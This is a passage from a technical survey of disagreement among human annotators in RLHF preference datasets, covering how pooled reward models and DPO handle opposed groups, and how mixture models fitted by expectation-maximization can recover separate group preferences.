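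The vote counts show that the outlier on the aesthetics panel was not simply the reverse of the other four. Together, the average tau and the average size of the majority imply that this panel was unanimous on about 16 percent of comparisons. Suppose four designers each choose a given design with probability $p$, while the fifth, who wants the opposite just as strongly, chooses it with probability $1-p$. All five then agree with probability

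$$p^4(1-p) + (1-p)^4p,$$

which is never more than 1/12, or about 8 percent. Someone whose choices are unrelated to the others', or only weakly opposed to them, could still fit the counts. An average tau with the other four that is reliably below zero would indicate opposition, while one near zero would indicate either carelessness or unrelated tastes.

Zhu and colleagues suggest giving such designers' labels less weight or collecting them again. Less weight makes sense if a designer was careless, but it would also discount a designer who reliably holds a minority view.

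### How often researchers have found two opposed groups

None of the studies behind these datasets reports two groups of annotators who agree within their own group and reliably choose opposite responses. The overall agreement coefficients are all positive. Zhang and colleagues give a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, close to the 0.248 in DesignPref. The clearly negative values described earlier, such as −0.08 for the blanks in stereotyped sentences and −0.11 for the two tax law experts, had other explanations.

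This is weak evidence that opposition is rare, because none of the studies grouped annotators by their answers on some items and then tested those groups on others. Zhang and colleagues analyzed pairs of responses rather than annotators. Both DesignPref papers leave the search for clusters of designers to future work with more participants. We would also expect positive coefficients if groups agreed on most items and were opposed on a few. Strong two-sided opposition across a whole preference dataset remains possible, but these studies have not confirmed it, and opposition on particular kinds of item is largely unexamined.

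### What contested pairs have in common

Zhang and colleagues call a pair contested if annotators preferred different responses, leaving out pairs on which every preference was slight or a tie. By this definition, 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2 are contested.

Errors alone could produce figures like these. If annotators all had the same preferences and a fidelity of 0.9, four of them would still disagree on 34 percent of pairs, and three of them on 27 percent. But on 11 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 15 percent in HelpSteer2, some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. These disagreements are harder to dismiss as errors.

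The researchers read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. Three of them then independently labeled 50 more pairs from each dataset and agreed with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so their shares add up to more than 100 percent.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
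|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

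Some of these causes could divide annotators into lasting groups, but others probably could not. In one MultiPref pair, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses are 356 and 53 words long. People who like short answers may disagree with people who like long ones on hundreds of such pairs. In a HelpSteer2 pair, a user asks the model to pretend to be a database server. One response describes the server, and the other starts behaving like one. Annotators who interpret this prompt the same way have no particular reason to agree on the next ambiguous prompt.

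The share of disagreements caused by refusals depends heavily on a dataset's prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset about harmlessness, which may explain why safety and different ways of refusing are common causes of disagreement there but absent from the HelpSteer2 sample.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes rather than mistakes, but they inferred the causes from the responses without asking the annotators. Two responses often differ in length, so finding such a difference in 38 or 44 percent of contested pairs means little without the same count for pairs on which everyone agreed. They also don't show that any particular annotator reliably prefers short answers, which an explanation by taste requires.

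The same paper tested whether reward models can identify contested pairs. An ordinary reward model could do so by giving the two responses similar scores. The paper measured this with AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen uncontested one, so guessing gives 0.5. Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels reached 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2. Training on every annotator's label did not help, with values of 0.438 and 0.489.

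These models therefore scored the two responses in contested pairs about as far apart as those in other pairs. Language models acting as judges also picked a winner about as often on contested pairs in MultiPref (73.8 percent) as on pairs with clear agreement (73.1 percent). On HelpSteer2, they picked a winner somewhat less often on contested pairs (57.3 percent) than on pairs with clear agreement (64.6 percent).

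Zhang and colleagues did better with reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each response. The version that predicts a mean and a variance reached 0.615 and 0.582, with no loss of accuracy in predicting choices. The best result on HelpSteer2 was 0.648, from a model that predicts how many annotators will give each score from 1 to 5, which is still too low to identify contested pairs reliably.

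### The reasons designers gave

Peng and colleagues invited the twenty designers who annotated DesignPref to explain their choices on the 106 pairs that had split them 10 to 10 or 11 to 9. Thirteen took part and wrote a short reason for each choice, 1,378 in all. GPT-5 then grouped the reasons into themes.

The two sides often discussed the same feature but wanted opposite versions of it. On an account upgrade screen, some preferred a light theme and others a dark one. On a Bible app, some liked decorative images and others preferred a plainer layout focused on the task. On other pairs, people disagreed about whether the screen should have few options or many, or whether it should have a single prominent button or a richer set of controls.

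Peng and colleagues (2026) distinguished opposed tastes from different priorities. Two people may both like readable, polished screens, but one may care more about readability and the other about polish. They will agree whenever one screen is better in both respects, and conflict only when the more readable screen is less polished. Different priorities can therefore produce many close votes while the agreement coefficient for every pair of annotators stays positive. Opposed tastes for light or dark themes could produce negative coefficients, but only on pairs of screens where the theme decides the choice.

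The later paper also checked whether the reasons were stable. It split the prompts in half at random 500 times and scored each person's reasons in both halves. The typical correlation between halves was 0.92 for readability versus polish, 0.84 for simplicity versus completeness, 0.68 for the use of images, and 0.53 for light versus dark themes. The last figure came from only about seven people, because few had mentioned themes often enough. These correlations measure how consistent the explanations were, and someone who always writes about readability may not always choose the more readable screen. Splitting the prompts the same way could test whether choices are stable too.

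Participants kept 92.7 percent of their original choices when they wrote their reasons. This is an optimistic estimate of consistency because they could see their earlier choices. In the experiment described earlier, people who relabeled items after two weeks agreed with themselves only 74.2 percent of the time, although the tasks were different.

Experience may be another source of disagreement. According to the 2025 paper, all the participants had at least a year of professional experience, but the 2026 paper describes the same participants as ranging from students who had taken an introductory course to people whose jobs involved design. Comparing agreement within and between levels of experience would be a simple way to test this.

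### Answers that may not be preferences

Every explanation so far assumes that annotators had a preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues, whose paper is subtitled *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many did not. They draw on research on opinion surveys, where Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers to the same political question months apart. They divide annotators' answers into four kinds:

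- In a *non-attitude*, the person has no preference and answers because the task requires it.
- A *constructed preference* is one the person forms on the spot, so it changes with the wording or with whatever comes to mind.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from the task itself, for example when someone misunderstands it or does not read carefully.
- A *genuine preference* is stable over time and across equivalent wordings.

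Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person had rated the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave an ordinary reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These counts cover only ratings that changed a lot, so they don't show what share of all ratings are non-attitudes. The researchers also found that 20 to 55 percent of ratings of similar prompts were inconsistent, depending on which pairs they included. The higher rate is hard to interpret because it may include ratings of different responses, which deserve different scores.

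PluriHarms, in which annotators rated how harmful prompts were, can be used to test whether wording affects ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that they judged equivalent. Within these pairs, 16.7 percent of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

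Like other random errors, unstable answers of this kind do not lower agreement below chance, but they can hide opposition by moving a strongly negative coefficient close to zero.

A different problem, which the paper calls measurement non-invariance, can produce a stable negative value when annotators interpret the question differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will answer repeated items consistently, and they will disagree whenever the more informative response is the less supportive one. Neither repeating items nor testing the groups on new ones can reveal this. Only asking annotators how they understood the question, or giving them a more precise one, can separate a difference in interpretation from a difference in preference.

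The researchers report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts and moves the average rating by 13.2 points. To measure consistency, they computed how much each person's harm ratings varied within each theme, such as privacy, and divided this by the variation in an equal number of the same person's ratings drawn at random. They then split the annotators into consistent and inconsistent groups at the median of this ratio.

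Both effects are probably smaller than 18.6 percent and 13.2 points. According to the paper's appendix, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half of the annotators was kept, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half was kept. Seventeen would be 18.6 percent of about 91 prompts, while the total of 28 would be 18.6 percent of about 150. If there were 150 prompts, keeping the more consistent half changed about 11 percent of the verdicts. The 13.2 points are the difference between the two halves, and removing one half moves the overall average by half that, 6.6 points. Keeping a random half would also change some verdicts, so comparing the results with that baseline would show how many changes were due to the filter.

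The filter's definition of inconsistency is a more serious problem for anyone looking for opposed groups. Someone who rates one privacy request harmless and another dangerous gets a higher ratio than someone who gives every privacy request the same high rating, even if the distinction is careful. The ratio also correlated at −0.65 with the average harm rating, so the filter mostly removes permissive annotators. If strict and permissive annotators were two groups with different views, the filter would discard much of one group as noise. Repeated ratings of identical items are a safer basis for excluding people.

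### Tracing a disagreement to its cause

The causes of disagreement leave different patterns across items and people, and each suggests a different question to ask the annotators.

| Cause | Trace in the data | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | One person or one batch differs from the rest on most items, and the difference disappears after clearer instructions | "In your own words, what was the task?" |
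| Ambiguous prompt | Votes split on certain prompts, but different people side together each time | "What did you think the user wanted?" |
| Style | The same people side together whenever the responses differ in length, format or tone, whatever the topic | "Would you still choose this response if both were equally long?" |
| Refusal | The same people side together when one response complies and the other declines, and agree on most other items | "Should the assistant have answered this request at all?" |
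| Values | The same people side together on one subject, even when both responses answer the request in a similar style | "What would have to change in the other response for you to choose it?" |
| Carelessness | Agreement is near chance with everyone, including with the person's own earlier answers, and the person fails about half the control items | "Which do you prefer?", without showing the earlier choice |
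| Deliberate sabotage | Agreement is below chance with everyone on every kind of item, including control items, and the choices are stable | "Why is this response better?", about a control item |

It is best to repeat an item before asking for reasons, because people who see their earlier choice tend to defend it. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. This adds roughly 5 to 10 percent to the cost of labeling. A self-agreement kappa from 20 repeats has a standard error of about 0.2 when the true value is near zero, so 20 repeats are enough to identify someone who answers at random but not to rank the others by consistency.

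Annotators who misread the scale and annotators who deliberately sabotage the task can produce identical labels, because both consistently mark the worse response as better. Their explanations usually distinguish them. Someone who has reversed the scale will describe the good response as better and be surprised that the data records the other one as their choice, while a saboteur has to defend an empty or irrelevant response.

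A more careful saboteur could pass every control item and choose dishonestly on only one subject, such as requests about a particular company or politician. The labels would look the same as those of someone with sincere minority views, and the saboteur could give plausible reasons for them. Detecting this takes evidence from outside the labels, such as several accounts belonging to one person or a payment from someone with an interest in the result.

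## What a single reward model learns from opposed groups, and what the data cannot reveal

Developers usually train a reward model on all the annotators' labels together, without any record of who gave which label. The model has to give each response a single score, even if half the annotators want the opposite of what the other half want.

### How opposite preferences cancel

Suppose one group scores response A 2 points higher than response B, and the other group scores B 2 points higher than A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a member of the first group chooses A with probability $\sigma(2) = 0.881$, and a member of the second with probability 0.119. In the terms used earlier, both groups have a fidelity of 0.88. If a share $p$ of the labels comes from the first group, the pooled rate at which annotators choose A is

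$$s = p\,\sigma(2) + (1-p)\,\sigma(-2).$$

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley-Terry training brings the model's predicted rates as close as possible to these pooled rates, giving more weight to pairs that occur more often. Closeness means low Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With a single pair, the fit can be exact, and A's fitted lead over B is $\ln[s/(1-s)]$. For a 60/40 split, $s$ is $0.6 \times 0.881 + 0.4 \times 0.119 = 0.576$, so the fitted lead is 0.31.

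| Sizes of the opposed groups | Pooled rate for A | Fitted lead of A | Average of the groups' own leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 60/40 | 57.6% | 0.31 | 0.4 |
| 70/30 | 65.2% | 0.63 | 0.8 |
| 80/20 | 72.8% | 0.99 | 1.2 |
| 90/10 | 80.5% | 1.42 | 1.6 |
| 100/0 | 88.1% | 2 | 2 |

At 50/50 the reward model rates A and B as equally good, although no annotator does. At 60/40 it favors A, the majority's choice, but much less strongly than the majority does. It would learn the same score if every annotator slightly preferred A, by 0.31. Stronger preferences on both sides would increase this lead only slightly, because with a 60/40 split at most 60 percent of the pooled choices can favor A, which limits the fitted lead to $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$.

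With three responses, a single reward model usually cannot fit the pooled preferences exactly. Suppose the 60 percent group scores A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0, and the other group reverses those scores. The pooled rates are 57.6 percent for A over B, 57.6 percent for B over C and 59.6 percent for A over C. In a Bradley-Terry model, A's lead over C must equal the sum of the other two leads. Matching the first two rates would make that sum 0.61, which implies a rate of 64.9 percent for A over C. If the three pairs are equally common, training gives leads of 0.23, 0.23 and 0.47, which match none of the three pooled rates.

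These figures assume unlimited data and a model flexible enough to use it. Real reward models generalize from a few labels per pair. Those trained on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 did not score the two responses in a contested pair closer together than the two in other pairs.

### When the majority outvotes a stronger preference

The direction of the fitted preference can also be hard to defend. Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer A by 3 and 40 percent prefer B by 5. The average favors B, since $0.6 \times 3 - 0.4 \times 5 = -0.2$. But the pooled rate for A is

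$$0.6\,\sigma(3) + 0.4\,\sigma(-5) = 0.574,$$

so the reward model favors A by 0.30. The minority's lead of 5 instead of 3 hardly affects the votes, because people who prefer B by 3 already choose it 95 percent of the time, and people who prefer it by 5 choose it 99 percent of the time.

In a Bradley-Terry model, these leads measure only how consistently people choose, but averaging them treats them as measures of how much people care. Someone may choose the shorter of two greetings every time and hardly mind getting the longer one. The example shows that pooled training need not maximize the average score, but whether it *should* depends on whether a person with a 5 really cares more than a person with a 3.

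*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an example in which the stakes clearly differ. A company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, who mostly come from high-income families. Most of these customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This slightly improves the answers for most users, but the students who need the grant may never hear of it.

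The same paper also trained reward models on real labels collected under two different instructions. In half of the HH-RLHF dataset, annotators chose the more helpful response, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. These aims conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. The researchers tested the models on pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful. A user had obtained the harmful response with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.

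| Labels used for training | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model fell between the other two and still scored the harmful response higher in a quarter of cases. Here the conflict came from the instructions, but the model had no information about which instruction produced each label, just as it would have had none about an annotator's group.

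### Why pooled training follows Borda count

When there are many responses, pooled training ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average probability that an annotator prefers it to another response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for unlimited data, provided that every pair is equally likely to appear and the model can give each response any score.

At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, apart from the effect of a small penalty on large scores. If the model predicted too few wins for a response, raising its score would improve the fit. A response with a higher score also has a higher predicted chance of beating any given rival, and so a higher average win rate. Ranking responses by score must therefore give the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate.

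When two groups are exactly opposed, the Borda order is the same as the larger group's order, even if that group has only 51 percent of the annotators. The minority brings the scores closer together but does not change the order.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a condition under which pooled training does rank responses by their average utility. Individual deviations from the population's average score for a response must follow the same distribution for every response and be independent from one response to the next. Ordinary noise may come close to meeting this condition, but opposed groups do not, because someone whose score for A is above average will have a below-average score for B.

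Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. An annotator who wants response A to win and sees B as its main rival can help A by marking B as worse than responses they consider worse than B.

### The result depends on which alternatives appear

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend the Borda result to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. DPO treats the change in a response's probability as its score. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training and $\pi$ the model after it, the implied score is

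$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training resists change. With unlimited data, these implied scores also follow Borda count.

Under this formula, a small lead can have a large effect. A lead of 0.31 multiplies the odds of producing A rather than B by $e^{0.31/\beta}$, which is about 22 when $\beta = 0.1$. If the two responses were equally likely before training, the model would then produce A about 96 percent of the time, even though only 57.6 percent of the votes favored it.

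Shirali and colleagues define Borda count over the alternatives that appear in the dataset, so the ranking of two responses can depend on how often a third appears. In their example, one group scores A, B and C at 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group scores them at 3, 9 and 4. B has the highest average score. In pooled comparisons, B beats A 50.2 percent of the time, but A beats C more often (57.5 percent) than B does (52.0 percent). If A and B are equally common, DPO ranks B first when C makes up 2 percent of the alternatives, but ranks A first when C makes up 4 percent. More labels would not fix this, because the annotators' preferences are the same in both cases.

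Another of their examples has three groups of equal size. One strongly favors long summaries, another strongly favors short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium length. Medium summaries have the lowest average score, but they win 50.3 percent of comparisons against each of the other lengths, so DPO ranks them first. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion", though a developer who has to choose one length for everybody might reasonably call it a compromise.

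To see how common such reversals are, the researchers used a model of choice to estimate scores for the answers to 1,519 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, treating political leanings as groups. For 306 questions, or 20 percent, they could change the Borda ranking by changing how often each answer appeared as an alternative. The top answer changed for 136 questions. The scores were estimates for survey answers that no one compared in pairs, so the 20 percent may not hold for chatbot responses.

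### What one anonymous label per person cannot reveal

A developer might hope to detect the groups from the pooled data and correct for them. With one anonymous label per annotator, that can be impossible. If two equal groups have exactly opposite scores, the pooled rate for every pair is

$$\tfrac12\sigma(g) + \tfrac12\sigma(-g) = \tfrac12,$$

whatever the lead $g$. Annotators who toss coins produce the same rate. Millions of labels would only confirm that every pair splits evenly.

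The data also don't determine average scores, even when the vote is uneven. In the earlier example, 57.4 percent chose A, but the average favored B. If everyone preferred A by 0.30, 57.4 percent would also choose A, but the average would favor A. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when people always choose the response they prefer, no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons. Shirali and colleagues extended this to models, such as Bradley-Terry, in which people choose less consistently between closer alternatives. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about choosing between whole language models: data that record only which response won do not show how to weigh a gain on one prompt against a loss on another.

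The average lead can be recovered if we know which group each label came from. Suppose one member of each of two equal groups judges every pair, and on one pair the groups' leads for A are 3 and $-5$. Both members choose A with probability $\sigma(3)\sigma(-5) = 0.0064$ and both choose B with probability $\sigma(-3)\sigma(5) = 0.0471$. The logarithm of the first probability divided by the second is $-2$, which is exactly the sum of the two leads, and half of that is their average. Shirali and colleagues use this to train a model that ranks responses by average score, using only the pairs on which all groups agree.

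The method discards many pairs when groups are opposed, and in this example it would discard 95 percent of them. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any loss that trains the language model directly on such labels and reliably finds the best average must discard every pair with disagreement. In a test with three simulated groups who liked long, short and medium-length text, the method raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6 to 93.9 percent. But the researchers kept drawing new labels for each pair until all three groups agreed, and real annotators would have to be paid for those extra labels.

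### Two labels from the same person

A second label from each annotator is enough to distinguish equal opposed groups from coin-flippers. If one group prefers "first" on two pairs of responses, the other prefers "second" on both, and fidelity is 0.9, then an annotator's two labels match with probability 0.82, as in the earlier calculation for two members of one group.

| One annotator's labels on the two pairs | Equal opposed groups | Coin-flippers |
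|---|---|---|
| First, first | 41% | 25% |
| Second, second | 41% | 25% |
| First, second | 9% | 25% |
| Second, first | 9% | 25% |

Each pair still splits 50/50 on its own. The difference is only in how each annotator's labels correlate across pairs, so it can't be detected unless the dataset records which labels came from the same annotator. A random code for each annotator is enough, without names.

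A second label on the same pair can show that differences between people last, but only a second label on a different pair can show that the same people keep siding together. People could all have firm preferences even if their choice on one pair didn't help predict their choice on another. With a fidelity of 0.9, they would repeat their own choice on the same pair 82 percent of the time, just as members of opposed groups would. On two different pairs, though, all four combinations in the table would be equally common.

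### Comparing more responses to the same prompt

Another way to get more information from anonymous comparisons is to compare more responses. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that when two groups each follow a Bradley-Terry model and there are at least five responses to compare, the pooled rates for all pairs determine both groups' scores and the groups' sizes, except for a set of cases of measure zero. The only remaining ambiguity is which group to call the first.

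Counting unknowns explains why five items could be enough when four are not. For $n$ items, each group has $n-1$ unknown score differences, and the relative size of the groups is also unknown, for a total of $2n-1$ unknowns. Each of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs gives one rate. Four items therefore give six rates for seven unknowns, while five give ten rates for nine. A typical preference dataset has two responses per prompt, which gives one rate for three unknowns.

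"Measure zero" means that scores and group sizes picked at random from a continuous range have no chance of being an exception, just as a random point in a square has no chance of lying exactly on a given line. Two groups of equal size with exactly opposite scores are an exception. Their pooled rates are all 1/2 whatever the scores are, so the rates cannot determine the scores. The paper's example of a failure is two such groups. Each item's weight in one group is the reciprocal of its weight in the other, which means its scores in the two groups are opposite.

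Zhang and colleagues suggest that analysts might justifiably assume that such cases don't occur in practice, but that would be a strange assumption when looking for opposed groups. The theorem also doesn't guarantee success if the groups are exactly opposed but unequal, because those cases form a set of measure zero too.

Even where the theorem applies, a single model can fit two groups' combined labels so closely that the groups are hard to detect. In the 60/40 example with three responses, the best single Bradley-Terry model predicts rates within about 2 percentage points of the true ones. With 1,000 labels per pair, the standard error of each rate is 1.6 points. Detecting two groups would take thousands of labels on every pair, and estimating what each group wants would take more. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a 2026 survey by Fang, Han and colleagues, calls these mixtures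 "notoriously difficult to analyze".

### Choosing among three responses

Asking annotators to pick the best of three responses can reveal opposed groups even if each person answers only once. Suppose half the annotators score responses A, B and C at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half score them at −2, 0 and 2. In the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of choosing a response is proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. Each group then picks its favorite 87 percent of the time, B 12 percent and its least favorite 2 percent. Together, the two groups pick A 44 percent of the time, B 12 percent and C 44 percent, whereas annotators choosing at random would pick each response a third of the time.

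A single trio would not prove that there are two groups. Everyone might like A and C equally and B less, by 1.32, which would give the same three percentages. Two-way comparisons can rule this out, because A would beat B 79 percent of the time if everyone had those preferences, but 50 percent of the time if there were two groups. Trios with other combinations of responses can also rule it out.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, state the general result, taking the main theorem from a 2012 paper in econometrics. They assume that a person's score for a response is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, and that the weights vary from person to person. The aim is to recover the whole distribution of weights in the population from unlimited people. What is possible depends on what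 each person supplies:

- One choice between two responses is not enough. The proof is the example of two equal groups with opposite weights.
- One choice among three or more is enough under certain conditions. The features of the responses must vary freely over a range that includes zero, people's weights must be unrelated to the responses they see, and extreme weights must be rare enough for the distribution's averages, variances and higher moments to determine it.
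- Many choices between two responses are also enough if they are varied. They then reveal each person's weights directly, although the number needed grows with the number of features.

The paper's proof covers only one label per person, and its counterexample fails as soon as each person gives two, as the table above shows. But the abstract says that binary comparisons are insufficient with "finite user data", which would include two or even twenty labels per person. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), goes further and calls rankings of three or more responses necessary.

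Chidambaram and colleagues compared two-way and three-way choices using simulated people of three personality types, two of them exact opposites. Each person made one choice, and an algorithm tried to recover the types and train a model for each. After two-way choices, the models for the two opposed types predicted choices with 51.5 and 55.0 percent accuracy. After three-way choices, both reached 58.4 percent. Models trained on more data with the true types known reached 76.0 and 77.3 percent. Three-way choices helped, but the algorithm's models were still far less accurate than those trained with known types, even though three-way choices provide enough information in principle.

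### Lasting differences and hidden ties

An even vote can also come from the non-attitudes described earlier. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes the judgments on each pair with three numbers. A choice of A counts as +1, a choice of B as −1 and no preference as 0.

- $\mu$ is the average over the whole population, so a 60/40 vote gives 0.2.
- $\tau$ is lasting disagreement. Each person has an average answer that they would give over many repetitions, and $\tau$ is the variance of those averages between people.
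- $\alpha$ is the share of answers that would have been a tie, a refusal or "can't compare" if the form had allowed it.

If people without a preference choose at random when forced to, anonymous forced choices determine $\mu$ but show only that $\alpha$ is at most $1-|\mu|$ and $\tau$ is at most $1-\alpha-\mu^2$. An even vote could come from pure noise ($\tau=0$, $\alpha=0$), two firmly opposed sides ($\tau=1$, $\alpha=0$) or universal indifference ($\tau=0$, $\alpha=1$).

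Asking the same people again reveals $\tau$. If $D_{\text{diff}}$ is the probability that two different people disagree on the pair, and $D_{\text{same}}$ is the probability that one person gives different answers on two occasions, then

$$D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

For equal opposed groups with a fidelity of 0.9, different people disagree half the time and individuals contradict themselves 18 percent of the time. The difference is 0.32, so $\tau$ is 0.64. For coin-flippers, both probabilities are one half, so $\tau$ is zero. The formula requires a person's two answers to be independent apart from their lasting preference. If people remember their first answer, $\tau$ will look too large.

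Annotators can disagree persistently without being opposed. If half of them prefer A and the rest are indifferent, $\tau$ is positive although nobody prefers B. But a $\tau$ above $\mu(1-\mu)$ proves that people lean both ways. If nobody leaned toward B, everyone's average answer would lie between 0 and 1, and the variance $\tau$ of those averages could not exceed $\mu(1-\mu)$. This threshold is 0.16 for a 60/40 vote and zero for an even vote.

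If people use an explicit option to abstain only when they have no preference, the share who use it is $\alpha$. The option does not reveal $\tau$, because the people who do choose may be either divided or inconsistent. Identifying all three numbers requires both repeats and an option to abstain.

Estimating $\tau$ for a single pair takes a great deal of data. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data, where it had to distinguish a $\tau$ of 0.02 from one of 0.35. Their formula guarantees the right classification of one pair, with 95 percent confidence, after about 9,000 repeated judgments and 36,000 single ones. Such guarantees are very conservative, and their simulations used only 512 single labels and at most 64 repeats per pair, but few projects could collect even that much. Their basic estimate of $\tau$ is also biased downward when a pair has few labels, by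 0.2 with five labels and an even vote.

Averaging over all the pairs on one topic is more realistic. The formula also holds for averages, so we only need to compare how often people contradict each other with how often they contradict themselves. With 300 repeats spread over a topic, and many more comparisons between different people, the average $\tau$ has a standard error of about 0.06.

### What to collect

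The easiest improvement is to store a code for the annotator with every label and keep those codes in the public release. The next easiest is to have annotators judge many of the same pairs, and to show each annotator some of those pairs more than once.

| What to collect | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A code for each annotator, with several pairs in common | Whether the same people keep siding together | Why they do |
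| Repeats of the same pair | Whether differences between people last | Whether those people also side together on other pairs |
| An option to abstain or declare a tie | How many people have no preference | Whether the others have lasting differences |
| Some choices among three responses | Opposed groups, even with one anonymous choice per person | Who belongs to which group |
| Ratings of how much better a response is | How strongly people say they feel | Whether "much better" means the same to everyone |

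Three-way choices are most useful when a project cannot link labels to people, for example because of privacy rules or because each user of a public chatbot votes only once. With a fixed team of annotators, labeling more shared pairs is usually a better use of the same effort, and it also shows who belongs to which group.

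## Fitting a separate reward function for each group

Once a division into groups holds up on new items, the simplest next step is to sort the annotators and train an ordinary reward model on each group's labels. *Latent Preference Bandits* (2025) reports that such a two-stage method compares favorably with estimating the groups and their preferences together. But sorting first is difficult when annotators share few items or when some could belong to either group. A mixture model estimates the groups and the rewards together. Each group's reward predicts choices on any pair of responses, so the model can place two annotators in the same group even if they never judged the same pair.

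### The mixture likelihood

Let $\pi_g$ be the share of annotators in group $g$, and $r_g$ the latent reward function of that group. On pair $i$, annotator $j$ chose response $w_{ij}$ and rejected $l_{ij}$. The likelihood of all the labels is

$$L = \prod_j \sum_g \pi_g \prod_i \sigma\big(r_g(w_{ij}) - r_g(l_{ij})\big).$$

The inner product is the probability of all of annotator $j$'s choices if $j$ belongs to group $g$. The sum averages this probability over the groups, because $j$'s group is unknown, and the outer product multiplies the results across annotators.

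The sum over groups has to stand outside the product over each annotator's labels. Otherwise each label would have its own group, and one person could change sides from one pair to the next. In the earlier example with two labels per person, the formula above gives "first, first" its correct probability of 41 percent for equal opposed groups. With the sum inside, the probability would be 25 percent, the same as for coin-flippers. When each annotator supplies only one label, the two formulas are identical, which is why such data cannot reveal equal opposed groups.

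Some methods assign each label, rather than each annotator, to a group. *MiCRo* (2025) models each preference pair as coming from one of several latent subpopulations, whose weights depend on the prompt. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains several reward "experts" for robots and weights them according to the robot's movements. These designs suit criteria that change with the content, such as accuracy for a medical question and wit for a joke. The weights do not depend on who is judging, so these methods cannot separate two people who reliably disagree about the same pair.

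### Expectation-maximization

The usual way to maximize this likelihood is expectation-maximization, an algorithm that alternates between estimating the groups and estimating the rewards. *Latent Preference Bandits* credits Vigneau and colleagues with applying it to Bradley-Terry models in 1999. It works as follows:

1. Give each annotator a starting probability of belonging to each group. The signs of the eigenvector described earlier provide a good start, with probabilities near one half for annotators whose weights are close to zero.
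2. Fit each group's reward to everyone's labels, weighting each annotator's labels by $m_{jg}$, the probability that annotator $j$ belongs to group $g$. This means maximizing $\sum_j m_{jg} \sum_i \log \sigma(r_g(w_{ij}) - r_g(l_{ij}))$. Set $\pi_g$ to the average of $m_{jg}$ over annotators.
3. Use the new rewards to update the membership probabilities:

$$m_{jg} = \frac{\pi_g \prod_i \sigma\big(r_g(w_{ij}) - r_g(l_{ij})\big)}{\sum_h \pi_h \prod_i \sigma\big(r_h(w_{ij}) - r_h(l_{ij})\big)}.$$

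4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood stops rising.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting it amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. In step 2, the mixture only adds a weight for each annotator to this regression.

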